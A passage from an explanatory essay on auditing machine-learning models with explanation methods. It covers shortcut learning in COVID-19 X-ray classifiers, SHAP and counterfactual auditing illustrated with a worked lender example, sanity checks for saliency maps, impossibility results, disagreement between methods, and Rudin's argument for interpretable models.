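The main dataset copied the usual design, combining 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from a single US hospital with 408 positive ones from journal figures and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

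That drop is outcome evidence, which the auditors found without an explanation method. They then used saliency maps to look for the cause. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the corners of the image, the diaphragm, or the markers that distinguish the left and right sides of the body. The auditors used the COVID-negative training images as the baseline for these maps, and the maps looked similar with a baseline from the other dataset.

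The auditors then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose about a millionfold (13.85 in log-odds). As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four swaps raised the odds by more. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the odds sharply.

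The auditors considered other reasons for the poor results in Spain. Simpler models failed in the same way. The original models also failed that way when the auditors counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

The study's best argument for explanations is that some shortcuts also work in new hospitals. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a model that relied on it could do fairly well on outside data without detecting any disease. A saliency map might expose that shortcut, while testing at another hospital would not.

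The models probably put few patients at risk. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", although several hospitals had deployed at least one of them for unclear purposes. Janizek added that a model can seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that its problems become clear only across many.

### Newer cases

Researchers have since found the same fault in a foundation model, a general model on which other developers build. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained a COVID-19 classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a medical image model. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the positive and negative classes, was 88.6%, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the negative X-rays from the more varied of its two data sources. The researchers used a version of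 LRP that explains why a model treats two images as similar, and found that PubMedCLIP matched COVID-19 X-rays partly by the text written on them. A journal version of the paper, *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, appeared in 2025.

Every classifier built on PubMedCLIP might inherit this flaw, so an auditor who checked only the final developer's work could miss its source. The same researchers examined a model that detects defects in manufactured goods. Attributions showed that it relied partly on fine detail in irrelevant parts of the image. When the researchers switched to a better image-resizing method, which smooths out such detail, the share of defects the model missed rose from 4% to 26%.

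Attribution did less well in *All I Hear is Noise* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026), a study of five collections of recordings that researchers use to develop speech tests for conditions such as depression and Parkinson's disease. One collection, TORGO, has 15 speakers, seven of whom have dysarthria, which impairs control of the muscles used in speech. Jouaiti and Ma trained a classifier only on the parts of the recordings where nobody was speaking. It scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.82 for a classifier trained on the full recordings. The exact scores are rough because there are so few speakers, but a classifier trained without any speech should not have worked at all.

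Shapley values for TORGO pointed to loudness, which can depend on where the microphone is, so Jouaiti and Ma equalised the volume. The top attributions for the full recordings then shifted to features more clearly related to speech, such as variation in a resonance of the voice. But the classifier trained on silence still scored 0.92, so equalising the volume had not removed the shortcut. An auditor who looked only at the new attributions might reasonably have concluded that it had.

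### Tracing a shortcut back to development

A shortcut that an auditor has confirmed by editing inputs is good evidence that the developers collected data in which something irrelevant correlated with the right answer, and that they validated the model on data with the same flaw. It is weaker evidence that they were careless, since a whole research field overlooked the horse tags. To judge carelessness, the auditor would need records of what the developers checked.

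The AI Act requires the technical file to describe where training data came from, and anyone who read that the positive and negative X-rays came from different places could have predicted the problem. But a note that the horse photographs came from Flickr, though accurate, would not have revealed the tags. Attribution is most useful in cases like this, where the records are accurate but nobody has noticed the flaw.

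DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases, and that clinicians help identify likely shortcuts before training. The lender could make the same mistake as the X-ray researchers if it took its examples of default from a rival's loan book and those of repayment from its own customers. The model might then learn to recognise the rival's record-keeping.

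### When inputs depend on one another

So far, the auditor has treated the inputs as separate, but they often affect one another. *Model-Agnostic Auditing* (Hansen and Loftus, 2023) argues that partial dependence plots can therefore mislead a fairness auditor who has only black-box access.

In a simulation of 2,000 job seekers, age and gender affect work experience, which affects the chance of an interview. Only 23% of one gender apply, compared with 63% of the other, so the training data does not represent everyone looking for work. Getting older improves the chance of an interview for one gender and reduces it for the other. If a model uses only experience, an auditor cannot plot how its predictions depend on gender, even though gender has influenced every applicant's experience. If the model uses age, gender and experience, a plot of the effect of age averaged over both genders can hide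 the opposite effects.

The lender could run into this problem while trying to fix its model. Suppose it drops the postcode rating, leaving a score of 2 × income + savings. Suppose also that people in better-rated areas find better-paid work, so that income equals 3 plus half the rating. A partial dependence plot for the postcode rating would be flat. But with equal savings, applicants from areas rated 0 would still score 2 points lower than applicants from areas rated 2, because they earn less.

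White-box access would not fix this problem, although Hansen and Loftus present it as a weakness of black-box methods. The lender's auditor already knows the model's whole formula, but the formula doesn't show that postcode affects income. White-box access helps more with interactions, such as the opposite effects of age, because the auditor may be able to read them in the model.

Hansen and Loftus leave SHAP for future work, but it has the same problem. Suppose the auditor has revealed the applicant's postcode rating, which is 0, but not their income. The auditor could average over the incomes of all applicants, or only over incomes in areas rated 0. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using only the incomes in areas rated 0, but several of their methods for computing it use all incomes, as if income and postcode were independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification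 in explainable AI*, argue that using all incomes is right in principle and that Lundberg and Lee's definition is mistaken.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers another option, filling in hidden inputs according to what causes what. It also separates an input's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through other inputs. For the applicant with an income of 3, savings of 2 and a rating of 0, the new model gives a score of 8, against an average of 10. Savings get an attribution of zero whichever method the auditor uses, but the other attributions vary.

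| How the auditor fills in hidden inputs | Income | Postcode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From all applicants | −2 | 0 |
| From applicants who match on the revealed inputs | −1 | −1 |
| Causally, if postcode affects income | −1 | −1 (all indirect) |
| Causally, if income decides where people live | −2 | 0 |

When the auditor uses matching applicants, whichever feature is revealed first receives the full attribution. Revealing the postcode first does this by lowering expected income from 4 to 3. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature −1, so the postcode receives half the attribution even though the model no longer uses it.

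The right choice depends on the claim being audited. If the lender claims that its formula ignores postcodes, the auditor should fill in hidden inputs from all applicants. Postcode then gets an attribution of zero, which supports the claim. If the lender claims that living in a poorly rated area does not hurt an applicant's chances, that zero is irrelevant. A causal attribution would address this second claim, but the auditor would first have to establish whether postcode affects income or income affects postcode, which can't be determined from the model.

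Auditors may not realise that they are making this choice. Damen and colleagues list SHAP as a method that does not assume independent inputs. That is true of SHAP's definition, but the common shortcuts for computing it do assume independence. An auditor who relied on the list could take a postcode attribution of 0 as proof that living in a poorly rated area does not disadvantage applicants.

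## Counterfactual explanations and how many questions an audit needs

An auditor who uses SHAP has to choose a baseline and a way of filling in hidden inputs. A counterfactual explanation requires neither, because it compares the applicant with the nearest possible input that gets a different decision. For an applicant x, the counterfactual x′ is

x′ = argmin d(x, z), over all inputs z with h(z) ≠ h(x)

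Here h(x) is the model's decision on x, and d(x, z) is the distance between x and z. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, treat the distance more broadly as the cost of changing x to z. They say this cost should depend on the application, but many software tools default to a standard geometric distance.

Under the lender's original formula, 2 × income + savings + postcode rating, the rejected applicant at (3, 2, 0) is 2 points short of the cut-off of 10. Measured by straight-line distance, the nearest approved input is about (3.67, 2.33, 0.33). The changes of 0.67, 0.33 and 0.33 are in the ratio 2:1:1, the same as the model's weights. A step of a given length raises a weighted sum most when each input changes in proportion to its weight, so the smallest change that reaches the cut-off always has this ratio.

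One answer therefore shows that the postcode rating matters, and that one point of the rating counts half as much as one point of income. If the lender dropped the rating from the formula, the nearest approved input would be (3.8, 2.4, 0). The rating would stay at 0 because changing it would add distance without raising the score. For a weighted sum, a zero change in the rating means the formula doesn't use it, though postcode might still affect the decision through income.

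### Auditing a hidden model

In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) worked out how many questions an auditor needs with different kinds of explanation. In their set-up, a data scientist holds a model that must stay confidential. The auditor knows the type of model, such as a linear classifier (a weighted sum with a cut-off) or a decision tree, but not its details. The auditor chooses an input, and the data scientist returns the model's decision and an explanation of a kind they agreed on beforehand. The auditor then either asks again or gives a verdict.

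The verdict concerns "feature sensitivity", meaning that changing one particular feature can change the decision. Two inputs that differ only in that feature form a pair, and the pair is "responsive" if the decisions differ. For the lender, (3, 2, 0) and (3, 2, 2) are a responsive pair, because the first scores 8 and the second scores 10.

If no pair is responsive, a successful auditor must always answer no. If more than a share ε of pairs are responsive, the auditor must answer yes with probability at least 1 − δ. Neither requirement applies when the share is above zero but no more than ε, so a model that used the postcode against very few applicants could pass.

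The simplest method is to try random pairs without explanations. If 1% of pairs are responsive, the auditor needs about 300 pairs, or 600 decisions, for a 95% chance of finding one. The other methods use explanations and rely on the auditor knowing the type of model.

| Model | Explanation | Queries in the worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any | None | Grows as (1/ε) × log(1/δ) |
| Linear classifier | Counterfactual | 1 |
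| Linear classifier with d inputs | Anchor | Grows as d × log(2C/ε), where C depends on d |
| Decision tree | Path through the tree | Grows with the number of nodes |

Yadav and colleagues also give a general strategy from active learning, in which a learning algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled. The auditor keeps a list of every model that fits the answers so far, then asks the question guaranteed to rule out the most models, whatever the answer. The audit ends when all the remaining models would lead to the same verdict.

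Any method that can learn a model exactly in T questions can therefore audit it in T questions, but an audit may need fewer. If every candidate model that fits the answers so far gives postcode some weight, the auditor can stop without knowing which one is the lender's.

### Anchors and decision paths

An anchor is a box-shaped region around an input in which all or most inputs get the same decision. One anchor for the applicant at (3, 2, 0) is "income up to 3, savings up to 2 and postcode rating up to 1". The highest score in that box is 9, so the lender refuses everyone in it. The anchor's precision is the share of inputs in the box that get the same decision, which is 100% here. Its coverage is the share of all inputs that fall in the box.

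This anchor helps the auditor by ruling out every model that would approve somebody in the box. But the same applicant can have many true anchors, and some are useless. Suppose a model uses only income and approves everyone above a cut-off. Once the auditor knows that the model refuses an applicant with an income of 3, an anchor covering incomes from 0 to 3 adds nothing.

The same can happen with more inputs. For weighted sums with a cut-off of zero, Yadav and colleagues describe an anchor that contains only positive multiples of the original input, which all get the same decision whatever the weights are. (This anchor is a line rather than a box, but a tiny box around the applicant would be almost as unhelpful.) The auditor then has to learn the model from its decisions alone. Counterfactuals avoid this problem because a flat boundary has only one point nearest to the applicant, so even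 the least helpful truthful answer reveals the weights.

For a decision tree, the explanation is the series of tests that led to the decision. If none of them uses the postcode, the auditor changes the input so that it fails one of the tests, which sends it down a different branch. The auditor repeats this until the postcode appears in a test or no paths remain.

Yadav and colleagues also measured typical performance on three public datasets, Adult Income, Covertype (forest data) and Credit Default. Ordinary anchors, unlike worst-case ones, considerably reduced the number of queries needed. On Adult Income, an auditor who took up to 30 extra labelled points from the anchors needed less than half as many queries to estimate a linear model's weights as one who took none, and the estimate had a smaller error. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs for the deepest decision trees.

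| Dataset and feature | Nodes in the tree | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult Income, gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Covertype, wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit Default, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

These reductions are large, but every tree in the experiment used the feature in question, so the averages measure only how quickly an auditor finds a problem that exists. To show that the Adult Income tree did not use gender, the auditor would have to follow all of its roughly 580 paths. The comparison also somewhat favours explanations, because an auditor following paths answers yes as soon as gender appears on one, even though a tree can test gender and reach the same decision either way. Random testing has to find two people whom the model actually treats differently.

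### When one question is not enough

The one-question result depends heavily on how the data scientist measures distance. All the answers below are correct for the same lender, model and applicant.

| Measure of distance | Nearest approved input | Change in postcode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | (3.67, 2.33, 0.33) | 0.33 |
| Sum of the changes | (4, 2, 0) | 0 |
| Largest single change | (3.5, 2.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
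| Straight line, whole points only | (4, 2, 0) | 0 |

If the lender minimises the sum of the changes, it gains the 2 points by changing only income, which has the largest weight. The postcode rating stays the same, but this doesn't prove that the model ignores it. If the lender instead minimises the largest single change, it could change the postcode rating by up to as much as the other inputs without increasing that largest change. It could do this even if the model ignored the postcode, so a changed rating wouldn't prove that the model uses it.

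In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove that one counterfactual is enough to recover a linear classifier's whole boundary when distance is measured in a straight line or by another smooth measure. When distance is the sum of the changes to the inputs or the largest single change, their method generally needs p + 1 counterfactuals for a model with p inputs, so only four for the lender. The auditor also has to know which measure the lender used. Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (2025) assume this knowledge in *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* and admit that the assumption is often unrealistic.

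The problem in the last row of the table is probably the most serious in practice. XAudit's proof assumes that every input can take any value, but no real area has a rating of 0.33. If scores come only in whole points, the nearest approved input is again (4, 2, 0), and the one-question test fails even with straight-line distance.

There may also be several nearest counterfactuals. If all three inputs had equal weights and the lender minimised the sum of changes, it could change any one of them alone, and might well choose one other than postcode. The theorem also assumes truthful answers, which *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) does not.

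### More complex models

A zero change is much weaker evidence if the model isn't linear. Suppose the lender uses 2 × income + savings for most people but adds the postcode rating for anyone with savings below 1. The nearest approved input to (3, 2, 0) is still (3.8, 2.4, 0), because the region where postcode matters is further away. The auditor has learned only how the model behaves near this applicant.

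A change in postcode is stronger evidence, because it shows that the decision can depend on postcode whatever the type of model. If the nearest approved input has a different postcode rating, restoring the original rating gives a closer input. That input must be refused, or it would have been the nearest approved one. The two inputs differ only in that rating but get different decisions, so they are a responsive pair. In the original example they are (3.67, 2.33, 0.33), which scores 10 and is approved, and (3.67, 2.33, 0), which scores 9.67 and is refused. The argument works when distance is measured as a straight line or as the sum of changes, but not as the largest single change. The auditor can confirm the finding with two ordinary queries, without trusting the explanation.

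An auditor has to search much more of a complex model to clear it. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) presents an algorithm that does this for decision trees and random forests, which combine many trees. The algorithm requests the counterfactual nearest the centre of the input space, divides the space at the boundary it finds, and repeats this in each part until no counterfactuals remain. It recovers the model's decisions perfectly, and in experiments it needed far fewer queries than an earlier exact method for single trees.

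The maximum number of queries grows quickly with the number of inputs, however. By their formula, a tree that divides each of the lender's three inputs at 10 points could take up to 2,661 queries, still far fewer than the 100,000 possible applicants. With 20 inputs and only two dividing points on each, the maximum is about 7 billion.

The data scientist may also be unable to supply the nearest counterfactual. Artelt and colleagues report that finding it is computationally hard for combinations of models, such as random forests, and for most single models, though not for decision trees. Most existing methods find an input that changes the decision but can't guarantee that it is the nearest. For a language model, a counterfactual is an edited prompt, and there are too many possible edits to check them all.

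*Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples* (Alavi Razavi Ravari, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) examines how many queries counterfactuals still save when they are only approximately nearest. It assumes that as an input approaches the decision boundary, the error in its counterfactual shrinks faster than its distance to the boundary. The auditor can then move closer to the boundary with each query by asking for the counterfactual of the previous counterfactual. The number of queries needed to learn a linear classifier with three inputs to within an error of ε grows only as log log(1/ε). Without counterfactuals, it grows at least as fast as the square root of 1/ε.

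Most of the saving in questions therefore remains for linear models, if the assumption about errors holds. But XAudit's test checks for a change of exactly zero, and an approximate counterfactual may show a small change even when the model ignores the postcode. The auditor would have to decide how small a change to disregard.

For some other models, even exact counterfactuals barely help. Mansouri and colleagues consider decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules over yes-or-no inputs. When there are 20 inputs and distance is the number of inputs that differ, learning a list takes at least 262,143 queries in the worst case. They also consider a model whose answer depends on whether an odd number of certain inputs are "yes". Learning it takes almost one query per input, because every counterfactual can change the same input.

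That second model would be easy to audit, though. Flipping any input it uses always changes its answer, so an auditor could check whether it uses a particular input with two ordinary queries. Bounds on the number of queries needed to learn a model can therefore greatly overstate the number needed to audit it.

### Audits of approval rates

Audits of group outcomes have different limits from audits of feature sensitivity, which concerns how a model works. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, 2024) finds that no strategy beats random sampling for estimating properties such as demographic parity (equal approval rates across groups) when companies may manipulate their answers and their models are flexible enough to fit any data. For language models, *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a method that actively chooses queries from about 50,000 texts to estimate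 differences in performance between groups, using only the models' outputs, and reports the method's error after 250 queries.

Companies may prefer audits like these because exact counterfactuals reveal so much about a model. If the lender sent a rejected applicant the nearest approved input under straight-line distance, the applicant could work out the lender's entire decision rule. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, try to protect the model by comparing how it treats members of different groups. Their auditor estimates the largest gap in average decisions between any two groups and identifies where the gaps are widest. Many different models remain consistent with the answers, so the lender could keep its formula secret, but the auditor might not learn whether the postcode rating caused the gap.

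## Tests of whether explanations reveal known faults

Before relying on an explanation method, an auditor needs to know how often it exposes a real fault and how often it raises a false alarm. The rates in the lender's worked example were invented, but researchers can estimate real ones by planting faults. They train one model with a known fault and, to measure false alarms, another without it. They then apply the explanation method to both and compare the results.

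The researchers also have to check that the model has the fault they tried to give it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes between the features that determine the right answer in the data and the features that influence the model. A model may ignore a shortcut that researchers put in its training data, and a faithful explanation of that model would not mention the shortcut.

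### Models with scrambled parameters or labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps on image classifiers with drastic faults they had introduced deliberately. In one test, they replaced a trained model's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. In another, they shuffled the labels and trained a new model until it had memorised over 95% of them, but it did no better than chance on new images. A map that depends on what the model has learned should change sharply in both tests.

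Plain gradients, which map sensitivity to each pixel, passed, as did GradCAM, which marks the broad regions that matter to a network's last image-processing layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it calculates the gradients, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model.

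Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, its map still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of the attributions no longer matched the original ones. An auditor who judged the map by eye could easily have missed the difference.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that these results depend on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. A method that fails the original check is therefore suspect on images like those in that check, but it may still work on others. Passing shows only that the map depends on the model in some way.

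### Faults that developers might introduce

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted more realistic faults in a model that told birds from dogs. For one version, they pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. That model was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them, so it had learned the backgrounds.

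Most of the 15 attribution methods exposed this fault. The researchers scored how similar each method's maps were to an ideal map that highlighted only the background, with 1 meaning identical. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. The researchers also made a more lenient target by weighting the ideal map with each method's own map of the background alone, and all 15 methods scored at least 0.78 against it.

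The same methods did badly at revealing mislabelled training data. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared the maps for the mislabelled images with those from a model trained on the correct labels. The maps were very similar, with similarity scores from 0.73 to 0.99. If the lender's records wrongly listed some repaid loans as defaults, an auditor probably couldn't find those loans by looking at attributions. An auditor therefore needs to know which faults a method can detect, because a method that reveals one fault may miss another.

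### Confirming a suspicion and finding a surprise

In the background test, the researchers knew where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what the fault is. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and linked one class in each dataset to a signal, which was a small tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the signal to an ordinary image switched its answer to the linked class more than 85% of the time, and as healthy only if this happened less than 10% of the time.

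The table gives similarity scores for plain gradients and the tag. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity and scores of 0.5 to 0.7 indicate moderate similarity, by the paper's rule of thumb.

| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty model on tagged images, with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Healthy model on tagged images, with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
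| Faulty and healthy models on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The faulty model's maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but the healthy model's maps highlighted it almost as strongly for the X-rays and slightly more strongly for the dogs. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it, as with the watermarks that Clark and colleagues studied.

On untagged images, the two models' maps were not very similar. An auditor usually couldn't see this difference, because they have only one model and no version without the fault to compare it with. A map of an untagged image also can't highlight a tag that isn't there. The blurred background was harder still to detect with attribution methods, even when the researchers knew about it.

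Adebayo and colleagues also tried TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects a model's output. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it was less prone to false alarms. When they tested only ordinary clinical concepts, they could not tell the faulty model from the normal one. Similarly, in their study of 200 people, participants who were not warned about spurious signals did not clearly reject the faulty models with any of the methods.

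These results support using explanations to confirm a suspected fault much more than they support using them to find an unsuspected one. The lender's auditor already suspects the postcode rating and can test it. But if the lender had taken its examples of default from a rival's loan book, an auditor who didn't know this would have no reason to test for the rival's style of record-keeping.

Explanations can still reveal faults that auditors did not expect. Lapuschkin and colleagues were not looking for source tags when they examined the horse photographs, but the tags were visible and obviously irrelevant to horses. A counterfactual may also help when a cue is faint or missing, because it can strengthen or add the cue. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) gives the example of a face that a model classified as not smiling. The counterfactual changed the classification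 by making a watermark more opaque, without altering the expression.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) partly confirms the older findings. It describes a classifier that learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch in the training images. GradCAM could not reveal this shortcut on a misclassified test image that had no patch. Finding it required tracing the decision back to the training images, so an auditor would need access to the training data.

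Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine widely used explanation methods on simple images, tables and time series. They measured each component's true importance by removing it and recording how much the model's output changed. They report "significant limitations in current techniques". *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also calls detecting spurious correlations a significant challenge for current methods.

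The most encouraging result comes from Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*. They trained sound classifiers on clips in which a target sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter. They did not specify which shortcut their method should look for. The method finds the moments in each clip that most affect the classifier's output and silences the rest. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and a language model looks for descriptions that recur across 30 clips. The method keeps a concept only if it emerges from at least three of the six models' descriptions.

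Four of the five classifiers had learned the planted shortcut, since they did significantly worse on clips without the extra sound. Average recall for the liquids classifier, which was trained on clips that also contained women speaking, fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The method clearly exposed three of the four shortcuts. For the fourth, birds with wind, it produced only "continuous sound", so an auditor would have to listen to the clips to investigate.

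None of the five healthy classifiers produced a false alarm about the planted sound, but this is limited evidence because the clips used to explain them appear not to have contained that sound. The fifth classifier trained on paired sounds was a better test. Its dog clips contained ticking clocks, but it had not learned to rely on them, and the method correctly left clocks out of the explanation. Bolaños and colleagues have shown that software can find some shortcuts that nobody suspected beforehand, at least when the shortcut is audible in the clips it examines. They had only one real test for false alarms, which is too few to estimate a rate.

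### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate effect for each input, an input's attribution depends only on that input's effect.

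The theorem concerns questions about how the output changes when one input moves within some range around its current value. It requires that the baseline include values outside that range, and that the type of model be flexible enough to behave quite differently inside and outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough.

Suppose an auditor uses the attributions to decide whether a model has a certain behaviour. Sensitivity is the lowest chance of flagging any model that has it, and specificity is the lowest chance of clearing any model that doesn't. Under the theorem's conditions,

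specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss has a 50% chance of flagging a faulty model and a 50% chance of clearing a healthy one, and no rule based only on the attributions can guarantee a better combination. If a rule flags every faulty model with a probability of at least 90%, it clears some healthy model at most 10% of the time.

For example, suppose postcode ratings run from 0 to 4 and are equally common, and the lender adds points for the rating to a score based on income and savings. An applicant from an area rated 2 wants to know whether moving to an area rated 3 would help.

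| Points for ratings 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Average points | Attribution at rating 2 | Effect of moving to 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | None |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 10, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | −2 | +1 |

The postcode has an attribution of zero in all of the top three models, but moving would make no difference under one, help under another and hurt under the third. The last model behaves exactly like the second for ratings from 1 to 4. Its attribution differs only because it adds a large bonus for areas rated 0, which is irrelevant to this applicant's question.

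The guarantee is about the worst case, so attributions might still work well on the models that developers train. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with ten neural networks for each of eight public datasets, one of them on credit approval. They tested whether attributions could show if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients, LIME and a smoothed version of gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data.

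All the methods performed close to chance on images. This result matters less to auditors because the questions were about single pixels, and an auditor would normally ask about a whole tag or region.

The theorem does not apply to several kinds of question. If the model is linear, attributions can recover its behaviour exactly. Gradients correctly measure the effects of extremely small changes. Auditors can still use SHAP for its intended purpose, which is to divide up the gap between an applicant's score and the average.

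An auditor can also query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for a model that has ten inputs and whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries would detect a given sensitivity more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. Comparing a rating of 2 with a rating of 3 for the lender's applicant takes two queries.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result that holds even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. As a remedy, it proposes scoring groups of inputs together, and it proves a positive result for this approach.

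### When methods disagree

An auditor who uses several explanation methods to gain confidence may find that they disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists and found that 22 almost always used more than one method and 21 had seen methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

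Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement among six explanation methods. Their datasets included one on 1,000 German loan applicants and one on COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The methods disagreed more on the loan data, which has 20 inputs, than on the COMPAS data, which has seven. For a model that classified news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked regions almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and smoothed gradients had a correlation of only 0.001 across pixels.

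Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the lender example, the original formula was 2 × income + savings + postcode rating, and the rejected applicant had an income of 3, savings of 2 and a rating of 0.

| Method | Income | Savings | Postcode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| SHAP, from the average applicant | −2 | 0 | −2 |

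Each row is correct. The gradient shows how fast the score would rise with each input, gradient × input shows how many points each input contributed, and SHAP shows how each input moved the score from the average. An auditor who asked only which inputs were "important" could report that the postcode mattered as much as income or not at all, depending on the method.

Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to a group of practitioners, who had no settled way to choose between them. In two-thirds of the disagreements that involved a version of SHAP, they preferred it, often because of its theory or because it was common for that kind of data. Others chose whichever explanation matched their intuition, which is a poor rule for an auditor looking for surprises. Of the 14 who said they had encountered such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had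 no clear answer and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This might make explanations easier to use, but agreement would then be weaker evidence that a model is sound, because an auditor should expect explanations of a model trained this way to match even if the model is faulty.

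### Matching the method to the question

Defenders of explanation methods can reasonably reply that many of these failures come from vague questions, and that failing at one task doesn't make a method useless for another. Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods reveal a visible cue when the tester suspects it and chooses suitable inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves conclude that users should define the task precisely and then look for a method that solves it.

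For the lender, the auditor could write down the question "Does the postcode rating lower scores among applicants with the same income and savings?" The auditor would then train some models that use the rating this way and others that don't, and run the proposed method on all of them to measure its detection and false alarm rates for this question. If the method detected three-quarters of the faulty models, as in the audio study, and wrongly flagged 5% of the healthy ones, a clean result would raise the auditor's confidence from 80% to about 94%, compared with only 84% under the earlier figures.

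*UNMASK* (2026) similarly uses explanations of text classifiers to choose what to test, then takes its evidence from the model's behaviour. It first identifies cues that the model may be using as shortcuts, such as a word that tends to appear in positive reviews. It then looks at examples where the cue is present but the correct label contradicts it, and checks whether the model predicts the label associated with the cue more often than it does when the cue is absent. Only cues that pass this screening go on to tests with edited text.

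This reply is convincing for faults that an auditor can describe and reproduce. But validation on planted faults carries over to a real fault only if the real fault resembles them. The audio study's rate comes from four models, far too few for an auditor to rely on. When an auditor can easily test for a fault directly, for example by changing one number on a loan application, the explanation may add little.

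### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that auditors shouldn't have to rely on explanations of black-box models. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, people could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which people. Even an explanation that matches all of a model's predictions can misdescribe how the model works, because it can use inputs that the model never sees. Rudin thinks this happened when the news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

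Developers usually defend complex models as more accurate. Rudin replies that for tables of meaningful data, the difference is often negligible. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, it was no more accurate than a model with three rules, which predicted an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

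Simpler models also leave less room for data-entry errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain a mistake. People who can understand a model can notice problems in the data. In Rudin's project on New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements.

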